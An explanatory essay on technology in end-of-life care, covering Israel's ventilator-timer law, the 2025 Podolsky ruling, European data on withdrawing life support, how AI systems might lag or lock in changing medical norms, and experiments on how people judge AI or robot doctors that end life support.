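McGee has a better argument about equality. Suppose a doctor kept Yosef alive by squeezing a bag of air by hand. Stopping would mean not squeezing it again, which is an omission. It would be odd if replacing her hand with a motor turned the same decision into a killing. Barilan also uses hand ventilation, and adds an example from ordinary hospital work. When staff move a patient between rooms, they often use a ventilator that runs on the pressure in an oxygen tank, and they have to change the tank. By the Act's logic this is already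 cyclical treatment, because staff could decline to fit the next tank. Yet the committee, which included experienced clinicians, never discussed it.

Gilbar and Karako-Eyal cite an American survey in which about 60% of doctors found withdrawing treatment psychologically and ethically harder than withholding it. But 93% thought they should always respect a competent patient's request to withdraw it, so most of those who found withdrawal harder must have thought they should do it anyway. For the rest of that group, and for doctors whose religion forbids withdrawal, a timer offers a way to respect a patient's refusal of treatment without breaking a rule they believe in.

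Barilan worries that this solution focuses more on what the doctor physically does than on the patient. He criticises the Act for requiring no formal evaluation of patients who refuse life support, and for giving them no explicit right to hospice care. A patient might choose to let the ventilator stop when better care would have made him want to continue.

### What became of the timer

Halperin's committee wanted engineers to test the timer first on ventilators with no patient attached. Doctors would then try it with ALS patients who would accept ventilation only if they could stop later. These patients had the most to gain from the timer, but many of them do not have the six-month prognosis that the Act requires, because someone with ALS can live for years on a ventilator.

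Hadassah Medical Organization's *Safety of the Automatic Respiration Transfer System- Timer* (2012) is the registry entry for a study in Jerusalem. The hospital planned to enrol 20 ventilated patients between January 2013 and January 2014 to check whether the timer interfered with the ventilator and whether it worked at the right moment. The registry lists the study's status as unknown.

Siegel-Itzkovich reported that, at about the time the study was due to start, the health ministry set aside 50,000 shekels for each of ten timers. But Charles Sprung, the intensive care doctor in charge of the tests, said that the device had had repeated technical problems and that he could not predict when hospitals would get it. He had first-stage approval only for tests in which the timer would not switch off a patient's ventilator, and he would need separate approval to show that it could. In early 2015,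 Barilan wrote that Hadassah's ethics board had approved a pilot study a few weeks earlier.

The timer is a problem partly because engineers design ventilators to make accidental stops nearly impossible, while a timer stops the ventilator unless somebody acts. Barilan suggests starting everyone on an ordinary ventilator and moving only those who ask to one with a timer. This would be safer for patients who want to live, but it would bring back the doubt about adding a timer for someone already on a ventilator.

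A search in October 2026 found no report that a timer had ever stopped a patient's ventilator, but the search covered the years after 2015 only thinly.

Much of the rest of the Act has also gone largely unused. *Advance Directives in Israel* cites one study that found only 3% of older people had completed an advance directive, and another that found most doctors could not correctly define a dying patient. In *למות בכבוד*, Kamir (2024) argues that the Act applies to almost nobody and is so complicated that it deters people from trying to use it.

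Gilbar and Karako-Eyal interviewed Israeli doctors and found that practice differed from the law, particularly when a patient asked to come off a ventilator, when doctors had to decide in an emergency, and when relatives were involved.

In 2014, the attorney general suggested a way round the ban for a man with ALS who wanted doctors to disconnect him from his ventilator. The doctors would leave him connected but gradually lower the oxygen to the level in ordinary air, which would not be enough to keep him alive. A court accepted this. The Library of Congress (2015) reports that the Movement for a Jewish State strongly criticised the decision for damaging what the Act had achieved.

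### The Podolsky ruling

Michael Podolsky, 44, had been on a ventilator for about three years when he went to court in July 2025. ALS had left him able to move only his eyes, which he used to type on a computer, and he was terrified of losing that too. Ynet's *ALS patient undergoes court-approved euthanasia at Sheba hospital* reports that he asked the court to let his doctor gradually reduce the ventilator's rate and its oxygen. Three doctors, one of them a psychiatrist, gave opinions. The judge agreed within weeks, and Podolsky died that September, under sedation so he would not feel he was suffocating.

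The judge gave two main reasons. First, nobody would disconnect the ventilator. The doctor would reduce treatment to a minimum and add nothing more, so the process would remain passive. Second, under a separate patients' rights law, doctors should not force treatment on someone who refuses it.

The claim about passivity is hard to accept, because a doctor who turns a setting down acts just as much as one who presses the off switch, and does so repeatedly. By the standards of the 59-member committee, the timer would have been more passive. Podolsky's refusal is a much better reason for turning the ventilator down, but it would have equally justified disconnecting him.

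The ruling required the doctor to ask Podolsky again before reducing anything, and to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that he still wanted the reduction. His lawyer might have asked for a timer instead if a working one had been available, so the case is also some evidence that hospitals still did not have one.

### Ventilators that reduce support automatically

Some hospitals already use ventilators that reduce their own support, but these are meant to help patients recover. A closed-loop ventilator measures the patient's breathing, and in some models her blood oxygen, and adjusts its settings to keep the measurements within limits chosen by clinicians. It gives her less help as she gets stronger and more if she tires. Some models also test whether she can manage with very little support and alert staff if she can. Clinicians can override the machine, and they decide when to remove the breathing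 tube. *A prospective in-group comparison of the efficacy and safety of fully closed-loop*, an entry in the Australian and New Zealand trials registry (ANZCTR), describes a plan to compare a fully closed-loop mode with two others in a nine-bed unit at Hadassah, the hospital that was to test the timer.

How many decisions a device makes is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The timer makes none, but it could kill Ruth if it stopped her ventilator at the wrong moment. A closed-loop ventilator makes many, but if it gives her slightly too little help, her oxygen falls, and the machine or a nurse can correct the mistake within minutes.

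If Ruth's doctors agreed to withdraw support, a closed-loop ventilator would counteract the withdrawal by giving her more help as her breathing weakened. Somebody would have to switch off the automatic mode first.

### Software in assisted dying

Software has also been used in assisted dying. A law that took effect in Australia's Northern Territory in July 1996 allowed doctors to help terminally ill people die, until the federal parliament overturned it in March 1997. Four people died under it. Each gave the final confirmation to a computer program, which asked more than once whether the patient understood what would happen and continued only if the answer was yes. Like the timer, the program assessed nothing. The patient made the decision, and doctors, including a psychiatrist, had already checked the diagnosis and the patient's state of mind. But a patient who gave no answer would stay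 alive, whereas Yosef's ventilator stops if nobody does anything.

Philip Nitschke, the doctor who used that program with his patients, later proposed that software should also assess whether people seeking assisted death have capacity. This would be a much bigger change, because the software would replace one of the people who check the decision. In its favour, every applicant would face the same test, and clinicians often fail to notice that a patient lacks capacity. But someone could pass a test of understanding and reasoning while under pressure from a relative, or while suffering from a depression that treatment might lift, and there might be nobody else to notice if the program missed this. In Podolsky's case, a psychiatrist gave an opinion, a judge reviewed the evidence, and a doctor had to ask him once more before touching the ventilator.

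## How the norm on withdrawing life support changed

Israel put its rule on ventilators into law. In most countries, doctors' views on when to stop treating a dying patient have changed more gradually. Those views are part of a moral norm, a group's shared expectation about what people should or should not do. If a system learned its moral judgments before such a change, doctors may later think its advice is wrong.

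### The Ethicus studies

The Ethicus studies recorded this change in Europe. Researchers studied 37 intensive care units in 1999 and 2000, and returned to 22 of them in 2015 and 2016. In those 22 units, 2,807 patients died or had life support limited in the first period, and 1,785 in the second. Doctors had limited treatment for 68.3% of the first group and 89.7% of the second. Usually they withheld or withdrew it, and in a few cases they actively hastened death. The patients whose treatment was not limited were brain-dead or died after an attempt to resuscitate them.

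These percentages leave out everyone who survived with full treatment, so they do not give a new patient's chance of having treatment stopped. The 22 units admitted 22,081 patients in the first period and 13,625 in the second. Doctors limited treatment for 8.7% of patients admitted in the first period and 11.8% in the second. The share from whom they withdrew it rose from 3.1% to 5.1%. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that doctors limited treatment for a similar share, 10%, of patients admitted to all 37 units in the first study.

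The count includes patients who survived after their doctors set a limit, and such patients became more common. But among patients who died, the share whose doctors had set a limit still rose from 67% to 87%.

The table shows how often doctors limited or withdrew treatment among the patients counted in each region.

| Region | Limited, 1999–2000 | Limited, 2015–2016 | Withdrawn, 1999–2000 | Withdrawn, 2015–2016 |
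|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 82% | 94% | 36% | 44% |
| Central Europe | 71% | 90% | 27% | 43% |
| Southern Europe | 60% | 86% | 18% | 25% |

Southern units treated 47% of the patients in the first period but only 26% in the second, which makes the overall rise look slightly larger. If each region had kept its original share of patients, the later figure would still have been about 89%.

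### Quinlan, Cruzan and public opinion

Courts dealt with the withdrawal of life support long before the Ethicus studies. In 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan stopped breathing at the age of 21 and was left in a vegetative state. Her parents asked her doctors to turn off her ventilator, and the doctors refused. In 1976, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that her right to privacy included refusing treatment. It allowed her father to refuse treatment for her if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee first agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining consciousness.

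Nancy Cruzan, who had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, could breathe by herself but needed a feeding tube. When her parents asked to have it removed, the case went to the US Supreme Court. In 1990, the court assumed that competent people have a constitutional right to refuse such treatment, but allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing" evidence that Cruzan would have refused it. Former colleagues then reported more of her remarks, a state judge accepted the evidence, and Cruzan died that December after the tube was removed. Ruth's single remark to her husband would probably not meet Missouri's standard.

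Public opinion has moved in more than one direction. Gallup has asked Americans since 1947 whether doctors should be allowed to end an incurably ill patient's life painlessly if the patient and family request it, and support has risen from 37% to about 70%. But in Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said doctors should always do everything possible to save a patient also rose, from 15% in 1990 to 31% in 2013. In the Ethicus units, doctors limited treatment more often but actively hastened death less often, in 1.0% of cases, down from 2.9%. People can apparently change their minds about one kind of end-of-life decision but not another.

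### Why doctors limited treatment more often

Suppose doctors in 2016 stopped treating a patient whom doctors in 1999 would have kept on a ventilator. They might have had better evidence about her prognosis or a new law to protect them, or she might have been older and sicker. The decision would reflect a change in values only if doctors thought differently about which treatments were worth continuing.

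Mentzelopoulos, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and performance of an end-of-life practice score*, tried to separate some of these causes statistically. The overall odds (the number of patients with limits divided by the number without) rose about fourfold, from 2.2 to 8.7.

The rise in patients' age explains little of this change. The median age rose from 67 to 70, and each extra year was associated with about 2% higher odds, so three years would add about 6%. The rise in chronic illness explains more, because the share of patients with no chronic disease fell from 22% to 8%. Most chronic diseases were associated with odds 1.5 to 4.5 times as high. If having one doubled the odds, this rise would explain about two of the 21 percentage points.

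New laws probably explain more of the change. Six of the 22 units were in countries with end-of-life legislation in the first period, and 12 were in the second. The odds that treatment would be limited were 3.2 times as high where such laws existed. But a law can also restrict doctors, as Israel's ban on switching off ventilators does.

Doctors also learned more about which patients recover, but the studies did not record their forecasts. The median time before doctors first limited a patient's treatment fell from 4.0 days in the first period to 2.1 days in the second. Doctors may have become more confident in their forecasts, but more probably they had started setting limits earlier and for patients with better prospects, sometimes to respect the patients' wishes. The share of patients who survived after doctors withheld a treatment rose from 9% to 35%, and it should have fallen if doctors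 had only become better at recognising who was dying.

After Mentzelopoulos and colleagues adjusted for patients, laws and hospital practices, the odds of a limit on life support were 36 times as high in the second period as in the first. This estimate is hard to believe because the unadjusted odds rose only fourfold. In the same analysis, patients whose doctors' religion was unknown had 0.002 times the odds of patients whose doctors had no religion, which suggests that missing records distorted the results. Values probably did change, but these data can't show by how much, because the difference that remained after adjustment would also include improved forecasts and anything else the researchers didn't measure.

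A decline in religion among doctors does not obviously explain the change either. Patients of Catholic, Protestant and Jewish doctors had about two to three times the odds of a limit on treatment that patients of doctors with no religion had.

### How a norm spreads

Argument can change a norm. In 1983, an American presidential commission argued that withdrawing treatment is morally no different from withholding it. If doctors came to accept this, withdrawal should have risen faster than withholding. It did in northern Europe, where withdrawal rose by 8.5 percentage points and withholding by 3.2, and in central Europe, where withdrawal rose by 15.7 points and withholding by 10.4. In southern Europe, withdrawal rose by only 7.4 points and withholding by 16.8, so many doctors there may still have seen a difference between them.

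Professional guidance also seems to matter, but its effects are hard to isolate. Units with written protocols for relieving distress when treatment is limited had 15 times the odds of limiting it compared with units without them. This estimate is very uncertain because only one of the 22 units had such a protocol in the first period and five had one in the second. Units with written end-of-life guidelines had about half the odds of limiting treatment compared with units without them. Mentzelopoulos and colleagues find this hard to explain, though they suggest that guidelines may add little where a unit already has protocols, palliative care specialists and a clear law. *Evolution of European Resuscitation and End-of-Life Practices from 2015 to 2019* attributes changes in European practice to a combination of guidelines, trials, laws and education.

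Court rulings and laws can change what doctors do by reducing their fear of prosecution. Thomas Prendergast and John Luce found that the share of deaths following a decision to limit treatment in two American intensive care units rose from 51% in 1987–88 to 90% in 1992–93. The Cruzan ruling came between these periods, but so did other changes. Mentzelopoulos and colleagues examined 186 units around the world. Among the patients counted, 9.4% died after failed resuscitation in countries with end-of-life legislation, compared with 21.6% elsewhere. Countries with such laws may also have better palliative care, which could explain part of the difference.

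Doctors may also imitate colleagues. The share of counted patients who died without a treatment limit fell by about 65% in all three regions. Limits increased most in southern Europe because a larger share of its patients had died without one to begin with. Southern doctors could have been copying the north, but the pattern fits an influence common to all the regions, such as international guidance, at least as well. Trainees surely learn by copying senior doctors, but the Ethicus studies did not measure this.

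### Advice from an earlier period

Suppose that for a certain kind of patient, doctors limited treatment in 40% of cases in 1999 and 70% in 2016. A system that learned the majority's choice in 1999 would recommend full treatment for all of these patients. Doctors in 2016 would disagree with it in 70% of these cases, even though it could do well in a test on other records from 1999. The developers would find the problem only if they tested the system on newer decisions.

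The Ethicus records would be worse training data than ordinary hospital records from the same years. They contain no patients who recovered with full treatment, so a system trained on them would have no examples of the best reason to continue treatment.

A language model's moral views are harder to date because its training text comes from many periods. Researchers have built models that avoid this mixture. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained only on text from 1913 or earlier. It predicts descriptions of later events less well than descriptions of earlier ones, and this difference is much smaller in a modern model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, whose training text dates from before 1930, and warns that telling a modern model to answer as if it were living in the past does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Neither TypewriterLM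 nor Talkie could have learned a norm about modern intensive care, which did not exist when their training text was written.

A model trained only on old text may still not represent what most people thought at the time. *Chronologic* (2026) notes that written records are a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model trained on them might do poorly at answering from any particular point in time. A hospital should therefore test a language model on current cases, however recent its newest training text is.

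Retraining the system on new records won't necessarily solve the problem if its own advice has influenced them. Suppose doctors would limit treatment in 70% of certain cases if left alone, but the system, trained on old records, recommends it in only 40%. If doctors follow the system half the time, the new records will show limits in 55% of cases. A system retrained on those records will recommend limits in 55%, and the next set of records will show 62.5%. If doctors follow the system 90% of the time, the first update will raise its figure only to 43%. If they always follow it, the figure will stay at 40%.

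This resembles the way a forecast can confirm itself, except that no patient's later recovery could show that the moral advice was wrong.

Feedback can also make people too confident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who consult an AI that has learned from their opinions. Each person takes the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they already believed. The AI then learns from the person's increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

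The outcome in the model depends on the number of people multiplied by how much the AI trusts each of them and how much each of them trusts the AI. If the result is above 1, the group settles on a false belief, and otherwise it finds the truth. With 100 doctors, the result would be above 1 if both kinds of trust were above 0.1, where 1 means giving someone else's belief full weight.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with a language model and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised their views. On a political question that had divided them at the start, their opinions were nearly identical after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of ideas in users' messages fell after some new versions appeared but rose in other cases.

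The mathematical result concerns a fact with a true value, so it applies more directly to Ruth's prognosis than to whether her treatment should stop. It also leaves out conversations between people, and the researchers acknowledge that fact-checking could weaken the effect. But it shows how a hospital's doctors could become more and more certain without learning anything new.

### Models that track changing values

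In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could keep up with moral change over nine centuries. They further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model separately on text from each century, from the 13th to the 21st, and used the resulting 18 models to stand in for people of each period.

The researchers then gave another AI three tasks. The first was to match each century's values, and the second was to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI's answers also influenced the simulated people, whose values in turn influenced the AI. The researchers compared retraining on the latest preferences with extending recent trends into the future.

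Neither approach was consistently better. With one common training method, the best version that extended trends scored 6.75 on matching values, against 4.28 for the best version that only retrained. With another method, retraining scored slightly higher, at 7.03 against 6.95. The prediction results followed the same pattern. In the third task, extending trends with the first method damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions.

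The researchers call these results exploratory and admit that their simulated people reflected historical values poorly. The training text was nearly all in English, and Llama 3 had learned from modern text before they trained it on old books. A model built like TypewriterLM would avoid the second problem.

In the Ethicus figures, the share of counted patients with treatment limits rose by 21.4 percentage points in about 16 years. Extending trends like this one can mislead, since another rise of the same size would take the share to 111%.

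A more recent study, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), simulated 1,000 people, each with an AI assistant that learned their values. Each person's values changed through random exploration, contact with others, experience of current conditions, and the influence of the assistant, which pulled the person towards a running average of their past values.

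In a simplified version without exploration or contact with others, conditions change at a steady speed and people's values lag behind. The lag, in time steps, is (*a* + *l*) / (*l* × *w*), where *a* is the assistant's influence, *l* is how fast it updates its picture of the person, and *w* is how fast the person learns from experience. With the study's usual settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, people hold values that suited conditions 40 steps earlier. Without the assistant's influence, the lag is 20 steps. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls from 40 steps to 24.

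In the full simulation, people with influential assistants also recovered more slowly after a sudden change. They kept using the assistants because the assistants still agreed with them, even though both were out of date.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The simulated assistant knows only a person's past values, so it can only hold that person back from changing, whereas a real assistant might tell a doctor about new research or a good argument. The simulation also treats adapting to current conditions as beneficial, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change is sometimes morally necessary.

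People often give different answers without having changed their values, so an AI can also update too quickly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in factors such as dependent children, time on the waiting list and years of life they could gain. Participants completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and faced some of the choices more than once.

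On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated choice 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to simplify how they decided, and others to vary at random. Models predicted the less stable participants' answers less accurately, and the models' errors increased over time. A system retrained on a few weeks of hospital decisions could therefore misclassify tiredness as moral change. The Ethicus increase is too large and widespread to be only this kind of variation, but one small unit could easily be misled by its own recent cases.

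### Whether the change was an improvement

Mentzelopoulos and colleagues treat the increase in limits as an improvement in care. One good reason is that deaths during failed attempts to restart the heart fell from 22.4% to 6.2% of the patients counted. But the studies did not record whether each limit suited the patient's prognosis and wishes, so the limits may have spared some patients treatment they would have hated and deprived others of years they would have valued.

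A system retrained on these decisions would copy both. If most doctors underestimate how good life with a severe disability can be, even an up-to-date system will underestimate it too. ProgressGym has a related weakness. Its tests of progress reward closeness to the values of later centuries, although its developers say they make no assumption about the direction of progress. If slavery had returned in the last century of the data, values that supported it would have scored higher.

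Philosophers disagree about what moral progress is. Moral realists think there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone believes, and that norms improve by getting closer to them. On this view, doctors in 1999 and 2016 could both have been wrong, and counting their decisions would not show which group was closer to the truth.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer describes progress as extending moral concern to more beings. This view explains why abolishing slavery was an improvement, but it doesn't help much with the dispute over withdrawing ventilators, because both sides care about the patient.

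In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a way for people to solve the problems of living together. A rule against withdrawal kept patients such as Quinlan on machines that their families believed they would have refused. Allowing withdrawal eased this problem but may have created another by putting pressure on disabled patients to agree to it. Whether the new norm is better depends partly on how serious each problem is, and disabled people may judge that differently from doctors.

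In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count it as moral progress when people stop condemning something that was never wrong. This seems the best description of how people came to accept a patient's refusal of a ventilator. It fits Ruth's case less well, because nobody knows whether she would refuse.

Moral relativists deny that any moral standard is independent of people's own norms. They could still criticise current practice, because doctors who say they respect patients' wishes can fail to meet their own standard.

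### Who should update a system's values

If the developer decides alone, a routine software update could change a hospital's moral advice, as some of GPT's recommendations on the doctors' dilemmas changed between versions. Doctors could approve each update, but they would be judging their own habits. Courts can decide what the law permits, but they usually act only after somebody brings a case.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to give AI principles that people have agreed on through a fair process. The paper finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but warns that using AI may change people's norms. For end-of-life care, a fair process should include former patients, families and disabled people as well as doctors. Hospitals should also record which decisions followed an AI's advice,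 so that nobody mistakes the AI's influence for independent agreement.

Some updates don't need this process. Developers should correct a forecast when better evidence appears, and the system should follow a new law from the day it takes effect. But changing how much weight the system gives to a small chance of recovery is a change in values, so the hospital should announce it and explain why.

Suppose the hospital updated its system during Ruth's four-week trial, and its recommendation changed from continuing treatment to stopping it. Her husband would need to know whether the developers had learned something about brain injuries or had changed how much weight the system gives to a small chance of recovery.

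## Experiments on how people judge an AI doctor that ends life support

Ruth's husband might reject a recommendation from the hospital's system that he would have accepted from her doctor. Psychologists have found that people often judge the same moral decision differently when a machine makes it than when a human does, and they call this difference the asymmetry effect. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in decisions about life support, using eight experiments with 5,837 participants.

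People sometimes judge a machine less harshly than a human. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a military AI less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile. In another experiment, though, people disapproved when a rescue robot saved two drunk people who had caused an accident rather than their one innocent victim, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

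### Andy's ventilator

Laakasuo and colleagues set their story in 2051, when machine learning lets doctors forecast outcomes accurately. A man named Andy has been in a coma since a traffic accident five years earlier, and a ventilator keeps him alive. In the first experiment, one doctor reviews Andy's data, concludes that he will probably never regain consciousness, and decides what to do.

The researchers varied whether the doctor was a human or a robot, and whether the doctor turned the ventilator off or kept it on. Each participant read one of the four versions, chosen at random. If people simply disliked robot doctors, the robot would get lower ratings for both decisions.

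Participants rated six statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree), including one that the doctor "did what was right". Three statements were critical, such as "It is morally wrong to carry out such a decision". The researchers reversed the scores for those three before averaging all six, so a higher average means more approval.

Among 628 English speakers, the human doctor who turned the ventilator off scored 0.76 points higher than the robot that did the same. Their scores for keeping it on did not differ significantly. The researchers repeated the experiment with 301 Czech speakers, some recruited through science fiction conventions. The human doctor scored 0.52 points higher for turning the ventilator off, and the scores for keeping it on again did not differ significantly.

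These gaps are moderate. The margin of error for the English sample implies that the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, was about 1.25 points, so the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person who had rated the human and one who had rated the robot, the first would have given the higher score about two-thirds of the time in the English sample and about 62% of the time in the Czech sample, compared with half the time if there were no gap.

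An average gap can also hide large differences between people. If a quarter of participants rated the robot three points lower than the human and everyone else rated the two the same, the average gap would be 0.75 points. A hospital would then face strong objections from a minority of families rather than mild unease from all of them.

### An AI that only advises

In the next two experiments, one member of a team recommended turning off Andy's ventilator, and another reconsidered the recommendation and made the decision. The team was either two humans, an AI advising a human, or an AI advising a robot. The all-human team scored higher than the average of the other two by 0.57 points among 285 Finnish speakers and 0.77 among 401 English speakers. Approval was lower than for the all-human team even when the AI only advised and a human made the final decision.

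*People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) reports a similar result for moral advice in general. People preferred human advisers even when the AI gave identical advice.

Laakasuo's team then added the missing combination, a human advising a robot, and asked 1,154 people to judge both possible decisions. Approval for turning the ventilator off fell as machines took over more of the advising and deciding, while approval for keeping it on hardly changed. The evidence is firmer for the effect of a robot adviser than for that of a robot decision-maker. The test of whether a robot decision-maker affected approval more when the ventilator was turned off only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). The analysis also appears to have treated each person's two ratings as coming from different people, which makes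 this borderline result less secure.

### A patient who asks to die

In a further experiment, 830 people read about a patient who, unlike Andy, can say what he wants. He is elderly and terminally ill, feels that he is suffocating, and repeatedly asks his doctor to let him die. The doctor, again human or robot, does one of four things: never starts the respirator, withdraws it, gives a drug for pain that also causes the patient's death, or sedates the patient deeply so that he dies.

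Laakasuo and colleagues write in their abstract that the asymmetry disappeared when the doctor carried out the patient's request, whether by lethal injection or by removing the respirator. The University of Turku repeated the claim about lethal injection in its press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025). But the detailed results support the claim only for removing the respirator, where the human doctor scored 0.29 points higher than the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other three cases, including the lethal sedation, the human scored more than 0.44 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

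Even for the respirator, the gap may not have disappeared. The margin of error runs from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could be zero or as large as the 0.52 points in the Czech sample. In their main test, the researchers also found that the gap did not differ significantly across the four actions. They later dropped one of the scale's six statements because it gave odd results in this experiment, which is defensible but is another reason for caution.

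A request plausibly narrows the gap, because the robot no longer has to judge whether the patient would want to die. That would not help a hospital with Ruth, who cannot ask for anything.

### A robot nurse and an unwilling patient

The same group had already studied a machine that overrides a patient's refusal. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023), a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make a patient take medicine that would help but is not absolutely necessary. The patient refuses, and the nurse either forces him to take it or disobeys the doctor.

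In an experiment with 135 visitors to a Finnish library, people rated a human nurse who forced medication on a patient 0.97 points higher than a robot that did the same. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, they rated the human and the robot equally. The gap for forced medication reappeared in three more experiments, whether the patient was alive or dead the next day and whether the doctor giving the order was a human or an AI. Among nurses that disobeyed the doctor, people rated the robot that disobeyed an AI doctor highest.

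An anthropologist also read 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, the story in which the robot forces the patient. Many were so upset by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because she would know what she was doing to him. Others preferred a human because they could ask her for reasons, and because she could ask the doctor what the order meant. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible, and the residents were adamant that the robot was not responsible.

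These interviews help explain the ratings. A patient can plead with a human nurse, who might change her mind, but the residents thought that nobody could negotiate with the robot.

### Why people might object

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray proposed in 2018 that people dislike machines making moral decisions because they think machines lack a mind that can think and feel. This resembles Véliz's argument that a machine cannot act for moral reasons because it feels nothing. But if the lack of a mind fully explained the dislike, people should also have disapproved of the robot when it kept Andy's ventilator on. A defender could reply that people require a mind only for decisions to harm or override someone, but would then need to explain which decisions those are.

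Another difference is that Bigman and Gray asked whether machines should make such decisions, while Laakasuo's team asked whether a particular decision was right. Someone can object to a machine making the decision and still think it made the right one, just as they can think a child chose correctly but should never have had to choose.

Other evidence suggests that a more human-like mind would not necessarily help. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, 624 people saw a picture of a human or one of four robots, then judged that character's decisions about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Of the four robots, people rated the creepiest as closest to the human in mental abilities. Yet they condemned sacrifices by creepy robots more than sacrifices by ordinary-looking ones. The readers of Andy's story saw no picture, so they may have imagined very different robots.

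A simpler explanation is that people think robots are less competent. To test this, Laakasuo and colleagues told 1,089 people either that Andy's doctor worked very precisely and was praised by colleagues, or that the doctor made constant mistakes. When both doctors were competent, people rated the human only 0.15 points higher for turning the ventilator off, which was not significant. But they rated the human 0.47 points higher for keeping it on, where earlier experiments had found no gap. If doubts about competence explained everything, describing the robot as competent should have closed the gap for both decisions.

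Praise did not eliminate the gap between the nurses either. For forced medication, the human nurse scored 0.58 points higher when both nurses were competent and 0.68 points higher when both were incompetent.

The last experiment tested whether people object because machines cannot explain their decisions. All 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that turned the ventilator off. The AI told some of them that its method was easy to explain and briefly described it, and told the others why its method was hard to explain. It also claimed that between 77% and 97% of its past predictions had been correct.

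Participants clearly noticed whether the method was explainable, but an explainable method raised approval by only 0.21 points. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised it by about 0.02, and Laakasuo and colleagues estimate that about 12 points of extra accuracy would make up for an unexplainable method. Each factor accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The experiment included no human doctor, so it cannot show how much of the gap between humans and machines comes from poor explanations.

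The AI also explained how its algorithm worked, but most relatives wouldn't ask about that. Ruth's husband would want to know why a small chance of recovery was not worth waiting for. Explaining that might have a larger effect than describing a decision tree.

Laakasuo and colleagues discuss two other explanations. One, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer, is that turning off the ventilator of someone who might have woken up is a worse mistake than keeping it on for someone who never will. People who doubt the robot would therefore want it to keep the ventilator on. This fits the first experiments well, but it doesn't explain why people preferred the competent human to the competent robot when both kept the ventilator on.

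The other explanation is that people particularly object when a machine violates someone's autonomy. This fits the robot nurse case very well. It explains the judgments about Andy only if turning off the ventilator violates his autonomy and keeping it on does not, and the story doesn't include his wishes. The researchers suggest that future stories could include the patient's recorded wishes and the family's consent. If this explanation is right and Andy had refused long-term ventilation in an advance directive, people should object more to a robot that kept him on the ventilator than to a human who did so.

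None of these explanations accounts for all the results. Laakasuo and colleagues registered their plans before collecting the data, but they say their experiments should be read as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently. They also don't report the experiments in the order they ran them.

There is stronger evidence for the basic gap than for any explanation of it. When the researchers combined the seven experiments that included human doctors, decisions to end life scored about a third of a standard deviation higher if no AI was involved, roughly half the gap in the first experiment.

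The gap may also depend on what people are asked. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports that people found it less permissible for an AI than for a human driver to decide whom to sacrifice. But *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites research in which people judged the same harmful act more wrong when a human did it than when an AI system did, and blamed the human more. It also says that people shift the blame to the AI's designers. A family could therefore think a machine should never have decided about Ruth and still blame only the hospital.

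### Patients, families and clinicians

Most participants in the experiments with Andy were online volunteers with no patient to worry about. Surveys of people closer to end-of-life decisions have found a similar reluctance to let machines decide, though these surveys did not replicate the experiments.

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* surveyed 21 members of hospitals' patient and family councils. On a five-point scale, members agreed on average that AI has a role in health care (4.29) and strongly rejected letting it make treatment decisions by itself (1.38). The group was small, almost entirely white and highly educated. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 50% of respondents thought you could not trust a computer to make medical decisions and 23% thought you could. But 48% favoured using AI to check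 doctors' judgment, and 20% opposed it.

In ethics, too, people seem to prefer AI as a checker rather than a decision-maker. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 302 people considered using AI either to check whether others had followed moral rules or to make moral decisions. Preference for AI averaged 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. People asked about checking were more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%) and less likely to say that moral situations need humans (33% against 52%). On this evidence, Ruth's husband might welcome a program that checked whether the doctors had consulted him properly, even if he would not want it to recommend stopping her ventilator.

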